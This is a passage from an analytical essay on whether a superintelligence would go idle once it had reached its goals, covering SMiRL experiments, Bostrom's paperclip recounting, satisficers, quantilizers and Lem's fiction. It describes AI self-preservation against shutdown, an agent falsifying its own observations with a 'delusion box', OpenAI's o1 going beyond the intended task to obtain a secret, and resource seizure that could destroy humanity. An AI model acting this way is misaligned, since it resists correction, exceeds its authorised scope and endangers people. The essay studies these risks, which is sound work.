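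The agent would also want to survive. Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge-seeking agent must stop its surroundings from altering its program, because an altered agent may no longer choose its actions intelligently, and that the threat of death would make it more timid. The agent could also use more resources, since a bigger accelerator or a wider array of mirrors can answer questions that a smaller one can't. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has established a form of instrumental convergence strong enough to show that artificial agents would disempower humanity. But his doubts concern agents with all sorts of goals, and an agent rewarded only with information has an unusually direct reason to want better instruments.

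If curiosity were the only goal of Harris's machine, nothing would limit how many telescopes and particle accelerators it built, or where it built them, until it had answered every question worth asking.

### Noise, novelty and boredom

The 2011 design had a flaw that could produce something close to idleness. It rewarded the agent for receiving observations it had considered improbable. Such an observation always rules something out in a world without chance, but it may be noise if chance is involved. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, Orseau said that his earlier agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

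Aslanides and colleagues tested two agents of this type in their maze. After finding the dispenser, both stayed beside it. One of them gets 0.81 bits of surprise at every step, indefinitely, from a dispenser that gives a reward three times in four. An agent rewarded for gaining information could have got at most 6.6 bits from discovering the dispenser's location. The surprise-seeking agent stopped moving because a single square could surprise it forever, even though it had explored slightly less of the maze than an agent that moved at random.

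The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had been working on curious machines since the early 1990s, came to favour rewarding them for progress in compression. His agent keeps a record of what it has observed. If it discovers a rule that lets it store a million bits in 600,000, it gets a reward for the 400,000 it has saved. It gets no reward for going over a record it has already compressed, or for static, because no rule can make static shorter.

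Many later curiosity methods simply rewarded the agent for failing to predict what it saw. This leads to the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent exploring a maze finds a screen showing random pictures and stays to watch because it can never predict the next one. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) notes that rewards for learning progress avoid this problem.

An agent that loses interest in both the familiar and the random seems much like one that can be bored. Harris expected boredom to end in contemplation or a shutdown. The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou, in Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, expects it to lead to action, because boredom makes an agent aware that its situation is unsatisfactory and motivates it to do something else. An agent that could not be bored might learn the same fact over and over, or sit idle with no plan for change. Elpidorou therefore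 thinks that designers of autonomous machines will want to include something like boredom, but he worries about the results. He cites people who set forests on fire, stole a tank or gave themselves electric shocks because they were bored.

These cases show that boredom can make people do terrible things, but not how often it does, and a machine's boredom need not resemble ours. Elpidorou himself says it would be foolish to claim that future machines will certainly be bored. His account of the purpose of boredom is more useful here, because it implies that idleness would be an odd result of boredom.

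This assumes that the agent has something better to do. Suppose the agent with the light bulbs loses 0.1 points for every hour in which it learns nothing. Once it knows everything, it loses 0.1 points an hour whether it stays, leaves or smashes things, so the penalty gives it no reason to prefer any of these actions. If switching off stops the penalty, the agent switches off, as Harris supposed. The agent also has a reason to act if it can create something new to learn about. A reader of Harris's essay suggested that a machine that knew everything could deliberately narrow its awareness and divide itself into a community of minds. It could do this while remaining outwardly idle.

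A bored machine might just as easily look for novelty in the outside world. Living civilizations are hard to predict, and an agent that had exhausted everything else might start new ones or interfere with existing ones to see what they did. Boredom would make the machine idle only if every interesting option were internal, or if it could turn itself off and preferred to do so.

### The dark-room problem

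The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that living things act to keep their surprise low over time. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* explains that surprise, in this technical sense, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a creature's model of the world gives to what it senses. If a creature expects light 999 times out of 1,000, darkness has a surprise of about 10 bits and light has almost none.

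A brain usually can't calculate surprise directly, so on Friston's account it works on a quantity it can calculate, called free energy:

free energy = surprise + the error in the brain's estimate of what caused its sensations

The error can't be less than zero, so free energy is never smaller than surprise. The brain can therefore keep surprise low by keeping free energy low. It can lower free energy by improving its estimate or by acting so that it senses what it expected.

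Critics objected that if creatures want to avoid surprise, they should find a dark room and never come out. *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent book in which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats the objection. He thinks the small appeal of such a life shows that perception and action must be for something more than reducing surprise.

Friston answered an earlier set of puzzles about the principle, posed by Chris Thornton, in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* (2010). In 2012 Friston, Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark published a joint reply to the dark-room problem. They argued that a creature's surprise depends on its own model of the world, which evolution has supplied with expectations, such as having enough water and sugar in the blood. Most animals would find it very surprising to be locked in a dark room, and the longer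 they stayed, the thirstier and more surprised they would be. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the same answer, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might well expect to spend long periods in the dark.

The reply explains why a person leaves the dark room only if some of her expectations survive any amount of evidence against them. If she learned only from experience, then after a month in the room she would expect darkness, and it would no longer surprise her. If her expectation of being fed never weakens, however hungry she gets, and makes her go out and look for food, it functions like a desire to be fed.

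The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone reopened the dispute in 2020. Much of it is about whether a theory explains behaviour if an expectation can be found to fit whatever a creature does. If people go to parties because they expect to, and hermits stay at home because they expect to, the expectations seem to describe the behaviour without explaining it. Defenders can reply that some expectations have a source independent of the behaviour. For example, biologists can find out how much water an animal needs without watching whether it leaves dark rooms.

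The argument that a superintelligence would do nothing is weak whichever side is right about brains. Accurate knowledge alone would make a dark room unsurprising to a machine, so whether it stayed there would depend on whether its builders had given it expectations that evidence could not change, and on what those expectations were. A machine built to expect darkness would stay in the dark from its first day, when it knew almost nothing. But if it were built to expect a galaxy full of flourishing cities, it would have to build them, and knowing exactly how few existed would not reduce its activity.

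An organism that follows Friston's principle also never finishes. *The Dialectics of Free Energy Minimization* interprets the aim as sustaining the process itself, because disorder keeps returning and the organism has to keep resisting it. A knowledge-seeker with a short list of hypotheses can gain its last bit of information and stop, but an organism that has kept its temperature steady all day has to do the same tomorrow.

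### Keeping order in Tetris and Doom

Berseth and colleagues built agents whose only reward was avoiding surprise. Their method, SMiRL, starts each round of a game with an empty record. At every step the agent fits a simple statistical model to the situations it has met so far in that round. It then receives the reward

r = log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that the model gave to its present situation before seeing it. Familiar situations score higher than strange ones. The agent can therefore raise its score by staying where things are familiar or by making its surroundings more regular, and it learns to plan ahead for both.

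The results depend on whether the surroundings stay quiet by themselves. Berseth and colleagues call a setting stable if little changes unless the agent takes purposeful action, and unstable if events disturb the agent anyway. In a stable setting, doing next to nothing may be enough to avoid surprise. They illustrate an unstable setting with a cartoon robot in changeable weather. The robot could stand outside through sun, rain and snow, or it could build a shelter, which is unfamiliar at first, and then live there with every day alike.

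Tetris, in which blocks keep falling and will fill the board unless the player clears them, is unstable in this sense. The surprise-avoiding agent received no points for clearing rows or staying alive, but after 3,000 rounds of training it played almost perfectly, with no deaths, and matched an agent that Berseth and colleagues had trained on the game's own reward. It kept the board nearly empty because a full board was an unusual sight. Two agents rewarded for novelty built ever more varied piles of blocks and did worse over time. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to dodge fireballs. The video-game results are averages over six training runs.

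The team also tested a simulated humanoid, averaging the results over 12 runs. On a treadmill moving backwards at a metre a second, it learned to jump forward. When it began sliding towards a cliff, it braced itself against the ground and stopped at the edge. It kept its balance on a pedestal while the simulation pushed it and threw things at it. Humanoids that sought novelty jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, and so fell in a greater variety of ways.

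Berseth and colleagues measured how disordered each agent's experience was compared with that of an agent acting at random. Negative figures mean the agent's experience was more orderly than the random agent's.

| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | Surprise-avoiding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Doom, holding a line against enemies | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 |
| Doom, taking cover | −1.2 | −7.3 |
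| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 |

In Tetris and Doom, seeking novelty produced hardly any more disorder than acting at random, because disorder arose in these games anyway. The novelty-seeker could just watch it happen, while the surprise-avoider had to work to prevent it. In Berzerk, an older arcade game, novelty took effort to find, and the surprise-avoider ended up only slightly more orderly than a random player. Berseth and colleagues expected their surprise-avoiding method to do poorly at most older arcade games, since an agent can avoid surprise in them without learning to play.

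Only some video games have a dark room, where an agent can avoid surprise by doing nothing. A machine spread over a large part of a galaxy would have very unstable surroundings, including colliding mirrors, passing stars and neighbours whose plans it couldn't predict. If it had to keep watching them, it might try to make them all more regular, and the most orderly way to deal with an unpredictable civilization could be to get rid of it.

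The agents sometimes accepted surprise to avoid more of it later. In a simulated haunted house, enemies chased the agent, and the doors to a safe room were in different places each time. Searching for the doors exposed the agent to unfamiliar sights, but the safe room was calm. Rewarding the agent only for avoiding surprise didn't make it explore well enough to reach the room. It succeeded when the team added a curiosity bonus for visiting new places.

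*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes a simulation that applied SMiRL to energy pricing. The researchers added a reward for avoiding surprise, with a weight of 0.12, to the controller's usual reward. Energy use became steadier than under the ordinary controller, so even a very small weight on predictability changed how the controller managed something outside itself.

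These experiments are a fairly weak guide to a superintelligence. The rounds were short and the agent's record restarted with each one, and Berseth and colleagues describe surprise over long periods as an unsolved challenge. They also note that the choice of what an agent can observe strongly affects what it does, since it can't be surprised by something it doesn't sense. The agents couldn't change what they were able to observe; the Tetris player, for example, couldn't turn off the screen.

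### An agent that can choose what it sees

A powerful machine could probably tamper with its own observations. Ring and Orseau imagine four agents, each with a "delusion box" that lets it rewrite its observations before they reach it. One agent seeks reward, one seeks to achieve a goal, one seeks to predict its observations correctly, and one seeks knowledge. Ring and Orseau argue, with proofs for only some of their claims, that all except the knowledge-seeker would use the box regularly.

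The prediction-seeker would feed itself a simple, repetitive sequence and get every prediction right. It would have made its own dark room, and it wouldn't need to know much about the world outside. The knowledge-seeker would gain nothing by doing this. Orseau said in the MIRI interview that an agent can't fake new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would feed itself. He added that the agent places no value on jumping into a trap where every observation is the same, even though it would predict those observations perfectly.

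Ring and Orseau then drop the assumption that the agents are safe inside their boxes and let the outside world rewrite the agents' programs. The prediction-seeker has to guard against this, because a change to its program may end its supply of easy predictions. But it can't see the outside world while it uses the box, and whenever it looks outside, it may observe things it failed to predict. Ring and Orseau think it may still find the box very appealing.

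A machine that dealt with the danger once and then blinded itself would come closer to lasting idleness than any other agent here. Before blinding itself, it would have to be sure that nothing outside would break its power supply or program, perhaps for millions of years, so it might remove every possible threat. If it only hid, it would have to look out from time to time and decide after each look whether to act on what it had seen.

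## An agent that has reached its goal

A machine whose only goal is to avoid surprises has to keep avoiding them for as long as it runs, but a machine with a finite job looks more likely to stop. The usual example comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a machine's only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it seems to have nothing left to do, however much or little it knows about anything else.

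Bostrom doubts that an agent would stop once it had reached its goal. In a footnote to his 2012 paper, he described a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, he wrote, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specification. In a later version, quoted in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argues that a sensible agent would "never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed, because its evidence comes from senses that could be wrong. He expects it to go on making paperclips in case it is short. This reasoning applies to a machine whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. If the goal were exactly a million, making an extra one would spoil the result, so the machine would recount them instead.

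### One chance in a billion

Suppose a machine's utility is 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. It has counted a million and thinks the chance that it miscounted is one in a billion, so its expected utility is 0.999999999. If a recount uses no resources and has a 90% chance of catching any mistake, which the machine would then correct, the chance of failure would fall to one in ten billion and expected utility would rise to 0.9999999999. The gain is only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, but stopping would gain nothing, so the machine counts again.

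The recount is worth something only because the machine can still act on the result, by adding or removing paperclips.

If every further count catches nine-tenths of the remaining mistakes, the gains shrink quickly.

| Recount | Chance of failure beforehand | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Second | 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Third | 10⁻¹¹ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |
| Fourth | 10⁻¹² | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |

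An endless series of recounts would gain 10⁻⁹ altogether. Each one still beats stopping as long as it is free. The machine prefers to stop only when

cost of acting > chance of failure × share of failures that the action would put right

If each recount costs 10⁻¹² of utility, the machine makes three and skips the fourth. If each costs 10⁻¹⁵, it makes six.

As with the knowledge-seeker's fuel, using electricity matters to the machine only if it lowers the machine's own utility. But checking may endanger the goal. If each recount has a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing a paperclip for good, this deters the machine about as much as a utility penalty of 10⁻¹² would. It might then look for a safer way to count.

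The result of this calculation depends mainly on whether the machine has any uncertainty left. If it has none, it is indifferent between recounting and resting, like the agent that had tested all three bulbs. A nearly omniscient machine still has some, so it prefers recounting to resting when recounting has no downside. Learning more weakens this preference, but reverses it only if recounting has a downside that outweighs the remaining gain.

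Even with Bradbury's telescopes, the machine couldn't be certain it had reached its goal, because its memory could be faulty or it could be living in a simulation. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might give significant probability to the simulation possibility. According to the IEET essay, he imagines the machine building a huge computer just to think more clearly about how it might have failed.

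Rounding could produce exact certainty by accident. Computers' standard 64-bit number format has no value between 1 and roughly 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, so a machine that stored its chance of success this way would round it to 1 after about eight recounts. If it stored its chance of failure instead, it could continue for about 300 more, because the format can represent numbers as small as 10⁻³⁰⁸. Either way, the rounding would produce only a tie.

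### Guarding a finished job

What the machine does after reaching its goal also depends on exactly what the goal is. If the goal is to have made a million paperclips, the machine has succeeded once it makes them, even if they later rust. But if the goal is for a million paperclips to exist, it has to keep protecting them from rust, thieves and the eventual death of the Sun.

Protecting a goal that has been reached involves instrumental convergence. In an early case for it, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that without special precautions a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues more simply that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off.

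Bostrom lists five convergent goals that an agent would pursue because each raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The agent would try to survive, keep its final goals, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. He considers keeping the same final goals more fundamental than survival for software, which can make copies of itself. The paperclips need guarding, but another machine with the same goal could guard them just as well.

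An agent can have reason to act far away to protect something nearby. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), another of Omohundro's papers, explains that an agent can protect itself by making copies, or other agents that share its aims, and scattering them so that no single disaster destroys them all. According to Bostrom, a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet could still use resources from elsewhere to build stronger defences and to calculate better uses for the planet. He expects it to keep acquiring resources, perhaps indefinitely, even if each addition helps much less than the last, because distant resources would become so easy to obtain. The stopping condition for recounts applies here too, with the chance of an attack replacing the chance of a miscount.

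So premise 2 fails even for an agent that doesn't care about distant events for their own sake. The machine watches a passing star because the star might disturb the planet with the shelf on it. Bostrom allows for exceptions, since expansion may take too many resources for an agent without efficient technology, and a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything.

### What the theorems prove

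*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument. Its model has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and the agent always knows which state it is in. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

Suppose an agent will end up in one of four states and remain there. In one state it is off, and it can reach the other three only by staying on. Its goal assigns the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the states in some order, so there are 24 possible goals. The off state has the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, or three-quarters, the agent does best by staying on.

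Turner and colleagues measure power as the average reward an agent could obtain from a position, over a range of possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off can expect 1/2, and an agent with a free choice of three final states can expect 3/4. They prove that a larger set of options is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as a smaller set, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. Their result about avoiding shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time.

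The proof treats every arrangement of the rewards as equally likely, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good ones. They expect their main conclusions to extend to agents that are less than optimal or can't observe everything, but they don't prove this. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

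The agent in the model knows everything about its present situation, yet for most rewards it still avoids being turned off. But the theorem allows a kind of idleness. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that could idle in the middle of a room. An optimal robot tends not to settle in that spot, because there are many others, but it may well settle somewhere. In the four-state example, the agent goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there for ever. Staying might take a lot of work, since a state can describe the whole world. If the state includes a million paperclips, keeping them in existence counts as staying, even if it takes an army.

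In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds a weaker tendency. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia with random desires, so that no outcome is more likely to please her than any other. He proves that for any two actions in a one-off decision, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if the first would make her rich. Gallow adds that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to make it, because he values the money less than the time it would take.

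Gallow does find that Sia is biased towards actions whose results are more predictable, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. He warns against treating the last bias as an interest in survival. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if she lives. Most of her possible plans start with a round of roulette, so random desires will usually favour playing. He concludes that the biases "at best weakly" support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

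But comparing actions two at a time can hide a strong tendency. Suppose ten plans are equally likely to be Sia's favourite, and nine of them begin with better technology. She will probably begin by improving her technology, even though any two plans are equally likely to win when compared with each other. In reply to online comments on the paper, Gallow said he had wanted to prove things about every decision, not about one particular model. His results are therefore very general, but a real machine would face particular decisions, and some of those may resemble the choice among the ten plans.

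*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the claim that agents tend to want power, but that the claim may not predict much, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals. The paper adds that the claim would probably predict more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A near-omniscient machine that used a star's whole energy output might well be in that position.

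Gallow's results don't support the idea that a superintelligence would do nothing, either. Under his assumptions, if Sia knew exactly what each of 1,000 available actions would cause, doing nothing would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being her best choice.

### Designs that are meant to stop

A satisficer is an agent that seeks a good enough outcome rather than the best one. Its designer could count anything from 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips as success. That makes failure much less likely, but the chance stays above zero, so the machine still gains from a check that has no downside.

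The designer could instead let the machine settle for a 95% probability of success. According to the IEET essay, Bostrom objects that the machine might pick a strange way of reaching 95%. A plan to take over every factory on Earth meets that threshold just as a modest plan does. Once the job is done, doing nothing also meets it, so the threshold allows the machine to do nothing but doesn't require it.

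An additional rule could require the machine to do nothing whenever that keeps the probability of success above 95%. The machine would then rest, but not forever. If there were a 1% chance each year of an accident to the paperclips, its credence in success would fall below 95% in the sixth year, and it would have to check the paperclips on the shelf.

A goal can also include a time limit. Gallow suggests the goal of fetching someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. An agent with this goal would have no reason to hoard resources first, because that would only delay the milk. But after delivering the milk, it might hoard resources to make more certain that what it delivered was milk. A deadline would be better. If a machine's goal depends only on the number of paperclips at midnight tonight, nothing it does tomorrow can affect the result. Once it was certain that midnight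 had passed, it would be indifferent between actions. But if it thought there was even a one-in-a-billion chance that midnight hadn't come, it would still have reason to recount the paperclips, so a deadline needs to be combined with a small penalty for acting.

Bostrom considers an agent that heavily discounts future resources. It discounts the future effort of collecting them at the same rate, so the discount, unlike a deadline, gives it no reason to stop collecting.

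For an agent with a recurring goal, such as making ten million paperclips a year, extreme checking would be a poor strategy. Turning the Earth into a computer for counting paperclips could provoke resistance or wreck the supply of wire. After thousands of recounts, either would threaten next year's paperclips more than a miscount would threaten this year's. The agent would therefore have good reason to be careful, though it would never be idle.

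A penalty for side effects puts the cost directly into the machine's score:

score = utility − weight × size of the change it makes to the world

In the paperclip example, the penalty's weight can fall anywhere in a wide range. Making the paperclips is worth about 1, and all possible later checking is worth at most 10⁻⁹ in total. If the penalty is below 1 for making the paperclips and above 10⁻⁹ for building an enormous checking computer, the machine makes the paperclips and doesn't build the computer. Even a crude measure of change might be enough.

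Choosing what to compare the changed world with is harder. If the penalty is based on how the world differs from the day the machine started, the machine has a reason to stop anyone else from changing the world. If it is based on how the world differs from what would have happened without the machine, the machine may try to cancel the consequences of its own success, perhaps by preventing anyone from using the paperclips. More knowledge could make a penalized machine do less, because it would foresee side effects that a less knowledgeable one would miss.

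A quantilizer considers the actions that an ordinary person in its position might take, keeps a fixed percentage with the highest scores, and picks one of these at random. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions and it keeps the best 1%, or 10 actions. If the highest-scoring action would actually be a disaster, a maximizer is certain to choose it, while the quantilizer has a one in ten chance of doing so.

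A quantilizer that keeps only the best 1% of an ordinary person's possible actions is at most 100 times as likely as that person to take any given action. If the person would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000. But over 10,000 independent decisions at that rate, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. A quantilizer that had finished its job would do roughly what a conscientious person would do, such as count once more and stop. The design gives little guidance for a machine the size of a solar system, because no ordinary person has been in that position.

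### Whether a lazy machine would stay lazy

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that a machine with limited ambitions would keep them. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they imagine a very lazy person who finds an easy way to create a harder-working mind and hands over all the work to it. Similarly, a lazy AI might build a diligent one or cure itself of its laziness, if either was easy enough. In technical terms, they say, satisficers are not a stable equilibrium.

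The argument shows only that a satisficer would find building a maximizer acceptable, not that it would prefer to build one. But a satisficer that picks freely among acceptable plans has many chances to build one. If it made one decision a second and built a maximizer once in a million decisions, it would take about 12 days on average to build one. The maximizer might then protect itself from being switched off, so one such decision could be permanent.

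The argument is stronger for a machine that dislikes its own effort. Suppose a job takes it 10 units of work, while building a servant takes 1 unit and the servant then does 1,000. If the machine counts only its own work, it builds the servant. If it counts all the work that results from its decision, including the servant's, building the servant means 1,001 units and doing the job means 10, so it does the job itself and the argument fails.

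This machine also has a reason not to make itself more diligent, since its diligent future self would cause effects that it dislikes now. Bostrom's point about agents keeping their final goals would then help to keep it lazy. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in Philosophical Studies, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, lazy and ambitious machines both have less reason to stay as they are.

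The machine must dislike only the effects of its own decisions. If it disliked everything that anyone did, it would have a reason to stop everyone and would not stay idle. It would also have to recognize indirect effects. Giving an engineer a useful idea might lead to a diligent AI ten years later, and a machine that failed to foresee this could cause it even though its preferences had not changed.

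In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a machine that refuses to build such servants. They accept that developers could train an AI to turn down the idea and could penalize it for trying too hard. They predict that the result would be a "surface patch" that wouldn't survive as the machine reflected on itself and became much more capable. Their main reason is that pushing the world in one direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing it a little, but not too much, while avoiding making anything that pushes harder. They base this claim about what training tends to produce on a general impression of past research, not a proof or an experiment. So a machine that dislikes effects caused through others is coherent, but they doubt that anyone could reliably make one.

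In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky gives an example of an AI that kept trying. OpenAI was testing a version of its o1 model on a computer-security challenge in which the target had failed to start. The model searched the network and found a misconfigured control service. After failing to repair the target, it started a new copy of the target with a command that printed the secret it was supposed to steal. OpenAI had trained the model to solve hard problems, partly by noticing errors and trying other approaches, and Yudkowsky thinks such training naturally produces persistence. The episode is good evidence that a trained system may go to unexpected lengths to finish a task, but weak evidence about what a system does after finishing, because the model didn't yet have the secret.

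He also argues on commercial grounds that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. An idle machine is therefore unlikely to be the last one built, although this doesn't show that the first would be any less idle.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questions the assumption that a machine with a goal must be anything like a maximizer. She notes that choosing the best possible action every time takes more computation than any physical system could do, so everything that pursues goals falls short of maximizing, sometimes by a long way. A thermostat is at one end of her scale, a system that also controls the windows is further along, and one that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees is near the other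 end.

Grace imagines a machine built from a huge number of rules, each pairing a situation with a movement. It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make houses tidy, and it wouldn't try to become more consistent unless one of the rules led it to. A paperclip machine built this way might stop when its count reached a million, whether or not the count was right, because no rule told it to recount.

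She thinks buyers may prefer such systems. Employers often want staff who follow the rules, not staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and if maximizers cause havoc, buyers have a reason to avoid them. She accepts that there is also pressure in the other direction, since a machine that does its own planning saves its owner work. Even an agent that tries to become more consistent may not succeed. In her example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, considers bananas as good as oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that its ranking of oranges and pears is unreliable and makes them equal, but its preferences are still circular.

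Grace guessed that the systems of 2022 were closer to bundles of reflexes than to maximizers, and she said that those systems weren't the main concern. Her argument makes it more believable that a machine would stop once it reached its goal. But a machine made of fixed reflexes would struggle to gather knowledge of a whole galaxy, because it would have to solve engineering problems that no one had written rules for.

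### Indifference to human beings

Suppose the finished machine is indifferent to people and is still improving its defences. Some optimists say that the solar system is so big that the machine would leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky replies that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and that a machine enclosing the Sun would have to give up that share of the light to leave a gap for us. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but would have no reason to pay unless he wanted to. A machine that recounts its paperclips for a gain of one in a billion would be unlikely to overlook a similar share of its energy.

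Soares makes the same point about living things. An indifferent machine can take the energy in forests and animals as well as the Sun's vastly larger supply, as long as burning the forests yields more energy than it uses up. People are also a possible threat because they might build another superintelligence, and dismantling humanity could be easier than preparing for that.

Gallow doubts that anyone can settle this without knowing the machine's goals and circumstances. Humans might be useful to it, and an attack could have unpredictable results because they would fight back. That seems a good reason for caution if the machine is only slightly stronger than its opponents. A machine that could predict and defeat any resistance would have less reason for caution, so knowing more could make it more willing to attack.

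Yudkowsky calculates that keeping every human body running would take 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine that cared about us even slightly could give up that much. A machine that didn't care at all might still spare us if its designers had given it a penalty for acting that outweighed the value of our sunlight and the danger we posed. Our survival would then depend on that penalty, and the machine might stop sparing us if it found a way to collect the light that carried a smaller one.

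## Minds that are said to know everything and want nothing

A satisficer or a penalized machine might finish its job and stop because its designers built it that way. According to a much older idea, any mind that understood enough would stop striving, even if it wasn't designed to.

### Gods at rest

Epicurus, who taught philosophy in Athens around 300 BC, held that the gods are immortal and perfectly happy, and so have no troubles and make none for anyone else. He thought they don't get angry with people or do them favours. He meant this to comfort people by freeing them from the fear of divine punishment. In Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*, an Epicurean says that a god does nothing and enjoys its own wisdom and virtue.

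A generation earlier, Aristotle had described an even more withdrawn being. The heavens keep turning because his first mover attracts them, much as someone might cross a room towards a person they love, who need not do anything. The first mover spends eternity thinking, and since it must think about the best thing there is, it thinks about its own thinking.

Neither philosopher attributes these beings' inactivity to their knowledge. Epicurus's gods have no reason to act because they are already happy and nothing can harm them. Aristotle's first mover lacks nothing. On a common reading it also isn't well informed, because Aristotle says it is better not to see some things, and a mind that thinks only about the best thing would know nothing about Athens, for example. Bradbury's computer, by contrast, would look at everything but need a star for power and a supply of spare parts.

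More recent writers have given all-knowing minds very different wishes. According to Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, the novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined a cosmic mind as an artist whose works were whole universes. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought it would be a scientist that never ran out of things to learn. He relied partly on Gödel's theorem, which shows that no consistent list of axioms that a computer could print out can settle every question in arithmetic. A mind that wanted to know all of mathematics would therefore never finish. Physics is less clearly endless, and Dyson called that idea only "sort of plausible". The post's own guess is that the mind would wonder where it came from.

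### Lem's philosophers

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem came closer to the modern idea of an idle superintelligence. In his *Imaginary Magnitude*, the American military builds a series of supercomputers to plan its wars. According to the book's fictional foreword, the country spends $276 billion on them and gets a set of philosophers. GOLEM XIV announces that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrines or the country's position in the world, and doesn't change its mind when its owners threaten to dismantle it. A more powerful computer, Honest Annie, stops answering questions after nine months of education.

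The story is fiction, so it can illustrate the idea but isn't evidence for it. Even as an illustration, it shows a mind that still wants something. Piekutowski observes in *To Hear the Other* that GOLEM probably has an answer to every question that haunts humanity. Yet GOLEM tells its audience that it wishes to reach a summit "between the danger and the knowledge", and that it isn't aiming for omniscience.

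GOLEM is also busier than it might seem to a visitor who gets no reply. According to Lem's *Instructions (for persons participating for the first time in conversations with GOLEM)*, it usually gives a conversation between a tenth and a hundredth of its capacity. It can use its 90 outlets to work with research groups elsewhere while pursuing problems of its own.

Both machines eventually fall silent for good. The narrator of the afterword doesn't know whether they have left on some invisible journey or destroyed themselves by trying to become more intelligent. Lem later said readers should take GOLEM's parting from humanity with tongue in cheek.

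### Playing video games until the sun burns out

In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009), Boyden suggests that "a really advanced intelligence, improperly motivated" might realize that nothing lasts and calculate that the sun will burn out in a few billion years. It might then decide that inventing an even smarter machine is pointless, and play video games for the rest of its existence. Boyden finds this as plausible as the murderous machines in films. He compares such a machine to Marvin, the robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who has an enormous intellect but no big goal, and mostly sits around complaining.

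Boyden limits his claim to minds that are "improperly motivated". He thinks that motivation is separate from intelligence, and that designers have to supply it and each generation of machines has to build it into the next. If they don't, he expects the cycle of machines designing better machines to die out. He also suggests that a mind that can imagine far more possibilities might be unable to choose among them, or might become addicted to something that imitates the satisfaction it was seeking, as people do with drugs and e-mail.

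Boyden calls the result a fixed point, which in mathematics is a value that a rule leaves unchanged. If the rule is to halve a number and add 1, the fixed point is 2. Applying it repeatedly to 10 gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, getting closer to 2 each time. Boyden imagines a society similarly settling into watching videos forever.

But some fixed points repel nearby values. If the rule is to double a number and subtract 2, the fixed point is again 2, but someone who starts with 2.1 gets 2.2, then 2.4, 2.8 and 3.6. A society might stay idle if it were completely idle, but move steadily away from idleness if it had even a little ambition.

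Which of these happens depends on how much drive each generation of machines builds into its successors. If each generation has 10% less drive than the one before, the twentieth set of successors has 12% of the original drive. If each has 10% more, the twentieth has 6.7 times the original. Greater knowledge affects the outcome only if it changes how much drive the machines pass on.

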